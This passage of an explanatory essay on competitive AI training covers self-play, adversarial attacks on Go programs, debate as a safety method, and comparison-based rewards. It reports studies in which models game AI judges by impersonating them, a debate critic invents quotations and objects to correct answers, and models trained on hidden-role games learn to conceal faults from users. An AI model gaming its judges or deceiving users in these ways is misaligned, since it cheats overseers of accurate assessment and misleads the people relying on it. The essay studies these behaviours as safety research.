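with r + p + s = 1. Adding the three lines gives 3v ≤ 0, so v can't be more than 0. Reaching 0 requires p ≥ s, s ≥ r and r ≥ p, which is possible only if all three are 1/3. Problems of this form are called linear programs, and standard software solves them.

The opponent is represented only by three inequalities, one for each reply, so it doesn't learn or receive rewards. Zinkevich and colleagues describe linear programming as the traditional way to solve games of this kind, but to use it on poker, researchers first had to simplify the game drastically, for example to about 10⁷ states. Zinkevich's method, in which the players adapt to each other, handled 10¹² states. Adapting opponents were therefore very helpful in large games, though not necessary in principle.

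DeepStack, an earlier poker program that beat professionals, is an intermediate case. Its developers trained its network on randomly generated poker situations, with values estimated by search, instead of on complete games against itself. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go from randomly placed stones, because most such situations would never arise in a real game. DeepStack's developers dealt with this problem by using a good deal of human knowledge about poker. The search that estimated the values still had to work out how both players would act.

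Deep Blue became superhuman at chess without training against a learning opponent, and beat the world champion in 1997. It searched enormous numbers of positions, assuming that its opponent would find the best reply, and evaluated them with a method that strong players and programmers had designed by hand. Because people supplied so much of its knowledge, Deep Blue is weak evidence about whether learning systems need opponents.

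A network can also learn chess by imitating an engine rather than people. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind took positions from ten million games, had Stockfish evaluate the possible moves, and trained a network to predict those evaluations. Without any search of its own, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. During this training, a form of distillation, the network had no opponent and received no reward for winning.

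Stockfish, the model's teacher, was itself developed partly through competition. Its search considers the opponent's replies, its developers usually keep a change only after the new version has performed well in games against the old one, and its recent evaluation networks learned partly from positions produced by a self-play program. Distillation can let a model learn without playing, but it still depends on earlier work to determine which moves hold up against good replies.

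AlphaGo Zero's network illustrates what distillation loses. When the network played its most probable move without search, it had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the program that had beaten the European champion. With search, it reached 5,185. Much of its strength in play came from considering the opponent's replies during the game, which is different from facing a rival in training.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

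Self-play made Go programs superhuman without making them hard to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), an attacking program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker started from random play and faced successively later versions of KataGo, as in the ladder described above. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than copy it.

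The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, and a simple rule stopped that attack. The second attack won 97% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players. At ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games (72%).

The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker found a best response to KataGo, as scissors is to paper, but it is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs.

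People can also use the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving the program nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack to beat several other top programs.

The attack wasn't competitive by the three-part test, because the frozen copy of KataGo never adapted. A learner training against a fixed opponent found a weakness that years of self-play had not revealed. The result also shows that "superhuman" is ambiguous. KataGo outplays every person who plays normal Go, but it makes losing blunders that a novice could learn to avoid.

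#### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings, which worked against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this defence and two of their own. Their first defence trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. Their second replaced the type of neural network that most Go programs use with a transformer, the type used in language models.

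| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions (December 2023) | Making KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training from ring positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training from ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
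| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds are the most informative because they were a deliberate arms race between adapting opponents. The final defender beat every earlier attacker in the series. A new attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders still learned to beat it, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The defence still gave some protection, since this attacker won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. But the new rings would look much like the old ones to a person, and the defender had not learned a rule that covered them all.

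Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself, with the same habits, has little reason to explore positions that neither side would choose. Defending against any one fixed attack required few resources, so they propose training against many more kinds of attacker or using methods that maintain a varied population. Their evidence suggests that plain self-play is not enough, and gives some support to the idea that secure play needs adversaries. The experiments did not show that a larger population would remove the vulnerability.

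### Games that go in circles

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Such cycles make a game non-transitive, so a single rating for each player cannot predict every result. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games without hidden information, but may cycle through strategies without settling in other games. However, the proofs concern idealised versions of self-play, and KataGo's losses to the attacker show that a real program can be far from the ideal even in Go.

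*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that the games people enjoy have a common shape. If all possible strategies are arranged by skill from bottom to top, and the width at each level shows how many beat one another in cycles, the shape is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again near perfect play. The researchers found this pattern in nine games.

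They also prove that the middle can be very wide. Two Go players could use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, then play out a result assigned in advance to that pair of strategies. This makes any pattern of wins and losses possible, including a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play like this on purpose, but a learning program might move among weak strategies of this kind for a long time.

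Training against a population helps because it is harder to beat many opponents than one. Czarnecki and colleagues consider a simplified game whose strategies fall into layers, each of which beats every layer below it. If each new agent has to beat everyone in a large enough population, it eventually has to move to a higher layer, whereas an agent that only has to beat its predecessor can cycle among strategies in the same layer. This is the reasoning behind AlphaStar's league. Balduzzi and colleagues found that agents trained against a weighted mixture of earlier agents did far better than agents trained by plain self-play in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields.

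The Go attacks show that Go doesn't strictly have these layers. If every layer beat all those below it, the members of any cycle would have to belong to the same layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as amateurs. The spinning top may still describe most games between ordinary players, but it doesn't guarantee that a program near the top won't lose to a strange opponent far below it.

### Playing with strangers

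Negotiation is rarely zero-sum. If a seller would accept £8,000 for a car and a buyer would pay £10,000, they disagree about the price but both want a deal. Negotiators need to understand each other as well as bargain hard, and AI agents trained through self-play can develop a language that nobody else understands.

Suppose two people who can't communicate have to meet in a town with ten identical cafés and one railway station. Meeting at a café is worth 1 to each, meeting at the station is worth 0.9, and missing each other is worth 0. Two programs that train together will settle on some café and score 1 every time. If one of them then has to meet a program from a separate training run, which settled on a café of its own, their expected score is

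(1/10)(1) = 0.1.

Going to the station would have earned 0.9. Each pair has found an equilibrium, so neither member has a reason to change while it meets only its own partner. The problem arises when members of different pairs meet.

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other a limited number of hints, and share a score. Programs trained by self-play develop private codes, so that a hint about red cards might mean "play your newest card". They score very well with their own copies but badly with people or with programs from other training runs. In a method called other-play, researchers randomly relabel the colours for one partner during training, so a code that depends on red stops working and the programs have to rely on hints that a stranger could interpret. This improved their results with unfamiliar partners, including people,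 without any rival in training.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players, each in charge of a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Nobody can expect to win without allies, and allies often turn on each other. Researchers at Meta used only self-play to train a program called DORA to play without messages. It became superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player version it learned a style that was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. The researchers concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman Diplomacy.

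Meta's later program Cicero instead learned from records of human games and messages, then improved its planning through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. In a 2022 online league, it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues consider this human-level performance and attribute it to the combination of multi-agent methods and a language model.

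Human data played a different role in Diplomacy than in Go. Records of human Go games can help a player find good moves, but a better player can ignore them. Records of human Diplomacy games also show how the other players behave, and those players are part of the environment. An agent could learn this from its own games with people, which would fully count as experience but would be much slower. It would not learn this from more games against copies of itself, because the copies share its peculiar habits.

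### Language models in strategic games

Developers have begun to train language models on strategic games, though much of the evidence still comes from small tasks. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has one model play both sides of a conversation, with different instructions for each role. The model first learns to follow the rules from examples. The researchers then record matches between the two roles and use them for reinforcement learning, because the reward arrives only at the end of a long exchange and training during play would be slow. One of the two tasks is cooperative and the other competitive, so strategic reasoning here includes more than defeating an opponent.

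Practice may not fix every weakness. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) attributes the models' difficulties to broken links between observations, beliefs and actions. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict facts such as the opponent's strategy or the game's equilibrium from a model's internal activity. They tested three openly available models with 20 to 70 billion parameters in repeated matrix games, a form of Kuhn poker and a social deduction game called The Chameleon. This method distinguishes a model that never works out that its opponent favours rock from one that represents that fact internally but still doesn't play paper, two failures that look the same from outside.

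If a model represents its opponent's habit but fails to act on it, training against an adapting opponent is poorly suited to fixing the problem. A fixed opponent with a known bias would test whether the model acts on this information, and the correct response would stay the same long enough for the model to learn it. An opponent that changes its habits would give the model practice at forming beliefs from observations. Both kinds of practice could be useful, and SPIRAL's modest results in negotiation leave much room for improvement.

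### A rival for one task

One could argue that competition is necessary because superhuman AI should be better than people at everything, including poker and bargaining. If strategic skill requires adversarial training, superhuman AI requires it too.

The argument has some force in practice, because the strongest methods for large games with hidden information rely on simulated opponents that adapt. But a developer could meet this requirement by adding a poker simulator to a training programme that otherwise consisted of proofs, code and experiments. Simulated suppliers would be a suitable environment for teaching a model to negotiate, just as a simulated laboratory might be for teaching it chemistry.

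The opponent also doesn't have to appear in the model's own training. A model that learned programming only from test results could implement regret minimisation, a published algorithm in which two strategies adapt to each other, then run it and play the resulting strategy. This works for games whose rules someone can write down. It would be much less useful in a real negotiation, where the model would first have to find out what the other side wants.

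## Can competition supply a reward when nobody can grade the work?

Poker has rules that determine who wins a hand, but no comparable rules determine whether an essay is good or a research plan is promising. Developers who want to train AI on such work need another source of reward, and one suggestion is to hold a contest. A teacher who can't say whether an essay deserves 71 marks or 74 can often say which of two essays is better. If comparisons stay reliable where absolute grading fails, competition between essays could supply the reward.

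### Turning comparisons into ratings

The Bradley-Terry model turns a list of comparisons into scores. It gives every competitor a number and assumes that the difference between two numbers determines how often one beats the other. The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo designed for ranking chess players, uses the same idea. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected share of the points is

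1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.64, so without draws A should win about 64% of the games. A lead of 200 gives about 76%. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more for an unexpected win. If at most 32 points can change hands, a player rated 1600 who beats one rated 1700 gains 32 × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 20, while the favourite would have gained about 12 by winning.

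Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually trains a network to give scores whose differences predict which answers people prefer. So human comparisons are already part of what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, and an expert who undervalues unusual ideas will still do so when comparing answers instead of marking them.

Ratings also don't measure absolute quality, because adding 500 points to everyone's rating changes none of the predictions. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) avoided this problem for the board game Hex by fixing a perfect player's rating at zero, which was possible because a program can play perfectly on small boards. The same method isn't available for research plans, because nobody has a perfect one to rate at zero.

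A model that competes only with its own earlier versions can keep getting better at beating them without getting better at the task. Suppose a model learns to write essays this way, and each new version wins 64% of its comparisons with the previous one. Its rating rises by 100 points a round, so after ten rounds it should beat the original 99.7% of the time. The rating would rise by the same amount whether the essays had become more insightful or the judge simply liked long essays and each version wrote longer ones.

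Ratings can mislead even about who beats whom, and not only in games with cycles like rock-paper-scissors. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. Odds multiply in the Bradley-Terry model, so the first two results imply that A's odds against C are

(55/45) × (52/48) ≈ 1.32,

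which is a 57% chance of winning instead of 90%. No set of ratings fits all three results, and the error can grow quickly when near-copies of an agent join the pool. This is awkward for self-play, where near-copies make up most of the pool.

### When comparing works better than scoring

Comparisons do solve the problem of a judge's scores being too noisy to separate similar answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, trained agents on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip, with a language model as the judge. As the agents improved, their plans became more alike, and the judge's scores fell within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. When the judge scored the same plan again, the score changed by about as much as scores differed between plans.

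Group-relative scoring makes this worse because it usually divides the difference between each answer's score and the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the judge happens to give two equally good plans 0.84 and 0.86, their adjusted scores are −1 and +1, the same as if it had given them 0 and 1, and the model learns from the judge's random errors.

In ArenaRL, the judge instead compares two plans, then compares them again in reverse order to cancel any preference for the one shown first. Comparing every pair among 16 plans would take 120 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues first compare each plan with a reference plan to get a rough order, then hold a knockout tournament in which the likely best plans don't meet early. This takes 30 comparisons and ranks the plans almost as accurately as comparing every pair.

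In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write research reports, varying only how they turned a judge's assessments into rewards. The model scored 32.1 on a report-writing benchmark before training. After two passes through the training data, it scored 32.1 when the judge had given each report a single overall mark, 50.6 when the judge had compared every pair of reports, and 55.1 with the best tournament setting. But scoring each report separately on several criteria produced 50.7, and one tournament setting produced only 46.0. The same judge also scored the benchmark in these comparisons, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge, although Yang and colleagues report that the method works with other judges too.

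These tournaments fail the three-part test for competition, as does the group-relative scoring they refine. Yang and colleagues also warn that the tournament reward can't show whether training is still making progress, because it only compares the reports with one another.

Comparing answers helps a judge who has the right standard but scores inconsistently, but it can't help one who looks for the wrong thing. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, showed an AI judge two solutions to a mathematics problem together. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human rater.) The model in training learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

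### Who decides the winner?

Whether a contest gets past the limit on judges depends on who decides the result.

| Who decides | Example | What winning shows | Does it get past the limit on judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game engine or other grounded outcome | Two chess programs | Which side's actions had the better result | Yes |
| A human or AI judge | Two debaters | Which side convinced the judge | Only if the contest helps the judge |
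| The contestants themselves | Copies of a model that approve one another's answers | What the copies find plausible | No |

A grounded contest supplies a reward even if nobody understands the contestants. Two engineering teams could load their model bridges until one collapses, and someone who understood neither design could see which bridge won. But the test also scores each bridge by the weight it held, so a team could use the test without a rival.

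Letting the contestants decide fails for much the same reason as the rewards for agreement described earlier. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on the ones it approved. The model had to answer with little written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Over training, the share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded correct answers, approval stayed about the same and accuracy rose by three points, so the self-judged reward had caused the rise in approval.

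Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou asked models from three different families to judge the answers and counted an answer as approved only if all three accepted it. The panel still approved 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training. The judges tended to accept the same plausible-looking wrong answers. All three accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes had been independent.

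Making the judge solve the problem before using the proposed answer worked much better, cutting its approval of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. A judge that works independently and accepts only matching answers can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its rate of false approval on such problems is therefore at most

1 − (the share of them it can solve).

This guarantee is strong when the judge solves 93% of the problems but nearly worthless when it solves only 10%. The remedy therefore stops working when the model's work goes beyond what the judge can do.

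AI judges that reason before scoring can also be exploited. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with such judges scored very well with a separate, stronger judge because they had learned to write text that exploited AI judges. This text also scored well on a popular public benchmark.

### Debate

Debate is an attempt to use competition to help a person judge answers. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to argue in front of a person. Both agents answer a question, they take turns making short statements, and the person decides which agent said the most true and useful things. That agent wins and the other loses. Each argument changes what the opponent has to answer, so debate passes all three parts of the test for competition.

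"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller then only has to check how long the passport office takes, rather than compare every destination in the world.

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, but they also support it with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much computation it takes to solve different problems.

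Let H be a check that the judge can carry out quickly. If the judge answers a question q alone, she can handle only questions that H(q) settles. If one agent supplies a solution x, she can handle any question of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) holds?", because she only has to check the x she receives. This is the class called NP, and it corresponds to single-agent reinforcement learning. With an opponent who replies with y, the question becomes

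is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) holds?

The judge still checks only one x and one y, but she can now rely on the opponent to look for the most damaging y. With more turns, the same method works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six.

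1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16.
2. Bob knows that the second half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges it. Alice says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
3. Bob challenges the range from 13 to 16. Alice says there is one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16.
4. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice has to claim that 15 is prime.
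5. The judge notices that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge checked one number instead of 16. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, she would follow 100 halvings and still test only one number, although she could never count the primes in that range herself.

Single-agent training with the same judge couldn't settle this question unless the agent could find a short proof of its total. Debate is therefore the strongest argument for competition on work that people can't grade. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who never gets the last step wrong, which is why Irving and his co-authors call it an analogy.

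They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating agents chose the pixels. The agents could mislead it by choosing unrepresentative pixels, but they couldn't invent any, whereas a debater arguing about history or medicine can also make up evidence.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

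An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. A dishonest debater could divide an easy question into many subclaims, one of them false, that are too hard for either debater to settle. The honest debater then has to guess which subclaim to challenge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in experiments with human debaters as well as in theory.

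*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a related problem, which is that the original theorem could require an honest debater to do an impossible amount of computation. In the new version, an honest debater needs only a manageable amount, even against a liar with exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could check, and many correct answers have no such argument of a practical length.

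*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she has hidden a mistake so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can still win by assigning low probabilities, because Alice can't show that they are unreasonable.

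The cost is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose Alice's case has 100 independent steps and needs all of them. If Bob gives each step a probability of 0.99, the whole case has a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

even if every step is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest prover can win only if she can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. Without stability, the method rejects her argument, so it loses some true answers but doesn't accept false ones. They also assume that people can correctly judge the simplest subclaims. A revision of July 2026 corrects an error in the original theorem, which had defined stability in the wrong way.

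A prover-verifier game replaces the judge with a verifier that learns. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a smaller model, learns to tell good ones from bad ones, including bad ones written to deceive it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe a 2024 project led by Kirchner that used such a game to make solutions easier for a small verifier to evaluate. They point out that the project optimised for legibility rather than the truth of the conclusion. The verifier also has to learn from problems whose answers someone already knows, so using it on work nobody can grade means assuming that what it learned carries over.

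### Does debate help weaker judges?

In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but without such hidden information it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of its apparent benefit therefore came from giving the judge evidence, which a helpful assistant could also do.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. After the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People in a comparison group instead questioned one AI adviser that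 argued for an assigned answer. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The opponent evidently helped, but people who had read a debate were still wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%. AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that was not statistically significant. When copies of one model discussed a debate as a panel, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than a wrong one.

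Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps an AI judge. A strong model proposed answers to programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also worked without the critic and received only the proposer's defence. The critic raised the judge's score, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models. The changes for the other two pairs, +1.4 and −0.2 points, could be due to chance.

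Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of checking the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent criticism. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, and both could win. These gains are evidence that a capable second opinion helps the judge, but not that it has to come from a rival.

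### Training through debate

Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a source of rewards. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both "Alice", who solved a problem, and "Bob", who criticised her solution. The judge voted eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

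| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. Its more important advantage was stability later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then declined while the rewards kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With Bob present, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability would matter a great deal on work that nobody can grade, because a developer wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked.

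Bob's ability to adapt also seems to have mattered, because preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone. This is some of the better evidence that competition can help when there is no reliable reward.

The contest needed strict limits, however. Without a word limit, Bob soon won almost every debate because the judge found his long arguments convincing. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept him from explaining subtle errors. The researchers had told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to object anyway because his reward depended on Alice losing. When they weakened the judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment, led by Wells, in which accuracy rose even though the critic increasingly won with spurious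 objections.

A computer could check the answers to all these problems against a reference. Kenton and colleagues haven't shown that debate works for value judgements or open-ended research, where they expect a judge to find it harder to tell good arguments from plausible ones.

### Persuasion and truth

Any contest with a judge rewards persuasion, and AI is already more persuasive than people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes, but the AI systems changed people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. In another experiment, AI raised more than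 three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers, with both measured against a conversation with no appeal.

AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, but when limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as the debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People hardly noticed falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly they felt their partner had lied. Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later, but a training reward depends on the judge's view at the end of the conversation.

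These conversations show what an unaided judge misses, but they aren't evidence that debate fails, because they were one-sided and many concerned policies on which reasonable people disagree. If the judge can't detect a false claim, the opponent has to expose it, and a debater who makes 37 claims gives the opponent far more to answer than one who makes 12. Limiting message length removed AI's advantage over the elite debaters, just as it stopped Bob from overwhelming the judge.

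### Grading without a rival

Competition is not the only way to grade work that people can't judge on sight. The most direct alternative is to wait and see what happens. A forecaster who gives an event a probability p can receive the penalty

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance is 70%. An honest forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a bold forecast of 1 has an average penalty of 0.30. A model could become a superhuman forecaster under this rule without anyone following its reasoning, and without an opponent.

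Waiting for outcomes is slow, though, and one outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. Developers can shorten the wait by asking about events that have already happened but came after the model's training data ended. They can't do this for a new drug or an untested law, and they rarely learn what would have happened under the plan they rejected.

Formal verification avoids the wait when someone can state precisely what the work has to achieve. It has already let AI produce mathematics that few people could have judged unaided, and it can show that a program never performs a forbidden operation. But much of what people want is hard to state that precisely. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary of the debate experiment, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gives the example of a coding agent, which should write maintainable code, not just code that passes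 its tests.

People can also divide a large task into parts they can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two such proposals as closely related to debate. In factored cognition, a person breaks a difficult task into pieces small enough to complete. In iterated distillation and amplification, a model learns to do what a person can do with help from earlier models, then helps the person with something harder. Neither method needs an opponent, but hidden mistakes can defeat them too. Both also assume that the parts are easier to judge than the whole and that someone can tell whether the parts fit together.

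### When an opponent adds information

Suppose a model writes a report with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and a person has time to check ten. Choosing the ten at random gives a 10/1,000 = 1% chance of finding the mistake. An opponent who knows where the mistake is can point to it, and the person then needs only one check. The opponent has added information, because the person could recognise the mistake but was unlikely to find it alone.

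Competition can supply a reward here only if an opponent can find the mistake and a judge can confirm it. The judge also has to reject false accusations, or the opponent will earn as much by inventing mistakes as by finding real ones. Software bugs, arithmetic errors and misquoted documents often meet these conditions, and the judge can settle disputes about them using evidence other than the debaters' claims.

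Rivalry's advantage is in training the critic, since a cooperative critic could point the judge to the same step. Rewarding a critic for honest criticism requires someone to know which criticisms are right, whereas rewarding it for beating its opponent requires only the judge's verdict and so is possible when nobody knows the answer. When Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it learned only slowly, so cooperative training isn't easy even when the answers are known.

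Some disagreements, though, never come down to anything the judge can check. Two debaters could argue about whether a new mathematical concept will matter in 30 years, each citing past concepts that support their side. The judge would then have to decide which analogy is better, which may be as hard as judging the concept itself. With an opponent, the judge has to grade the arguments instead of the work, and training makes both debaters better at winning those arguments even if the judge gets no better at deciding them.

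## Is competitive training riskier than single-agent training on grounded rewards?

Training strengthens any behavior that raises the reward, whether or not the developer wanted it. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, for example, learned to object even to correct solutions. Competitive training therefore risks teaching any harmful habit that helps a model beat its opponent. A single agent trained on a grounded reward has no opponent, but it may still find harmful ways to raise its reward. Which approach is riskier depends on which harmful habits each one rewards and whether the model keeps those habits on other tasks.

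### Hiding information from other players

Competitive games can reward agents for concealing information. A poker player who shows everyone their cards loses money. Concealment matters even more in hidden-role games, where some players secretly belong to an opposing team, and in Diplomacy, the game Cicero learned to play, where a player can gain by promising support and then attacking. A theorem prover, however, gains nothing by hiding its plan from a proof checker, which responds only to the proof.

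In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on three hidden-role games. In one, two werewolves kill villagers by night, and the villagers try to identify them and vote them out by day. The model first imitated winning turns by stronger models. It then learned from wins and losses, playing one seat with frozen copies of itself as teammates against a fixed, stronger model. Its win rate on these games rose from 57% to 81% during this second stage.

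On the hidden team, the model accused players it knew to be innocent in 22% of its speeches after imitation and 40% after 240 steps of reinforcement learning. Statements it knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%. An accusation is safer for a deceiver because nobody can disprove it from the record of the game. On the other team, the model became more open under the same reward. Players who could secretly check one identity each night announced what they had found in 63% of speeches after 180 steps, up from 35%.

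To test whether any of this carried over outside the games, He and colleagues put the model in 290 conversations where it played an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product's zipper.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partly misleading | Outright false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winners | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
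| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning on the games shifted the model from lying outright to concealing and evading. It told half as many outright lies as it had before any training, but the share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. Evasions are harder to catch than false statements, so a person relying on the model might be no better off. He and colleagues had no comparison model trained for the same number of steps on something other than games, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the games themselves.

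Their main opponent was also frozen. Under the three-part test for competition, this was a single learner in an environment that contained opponents, and it still learned to conceal things.

### Exploiting other players

An agent that has to beat or persuade others benefits from understanding them. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained several models to infer each player's team from a record of what players had said and done. In the game Avalon, a seven-billion-parameter model improved from about 55% accuracy to 78%. Models also learned to steer other players' votes when rewarded directly for doing so, but rewarding them only for winning gave unreliable results. Good mediators need these skills as well as con artists, so the gains alone are not evidence of harm.

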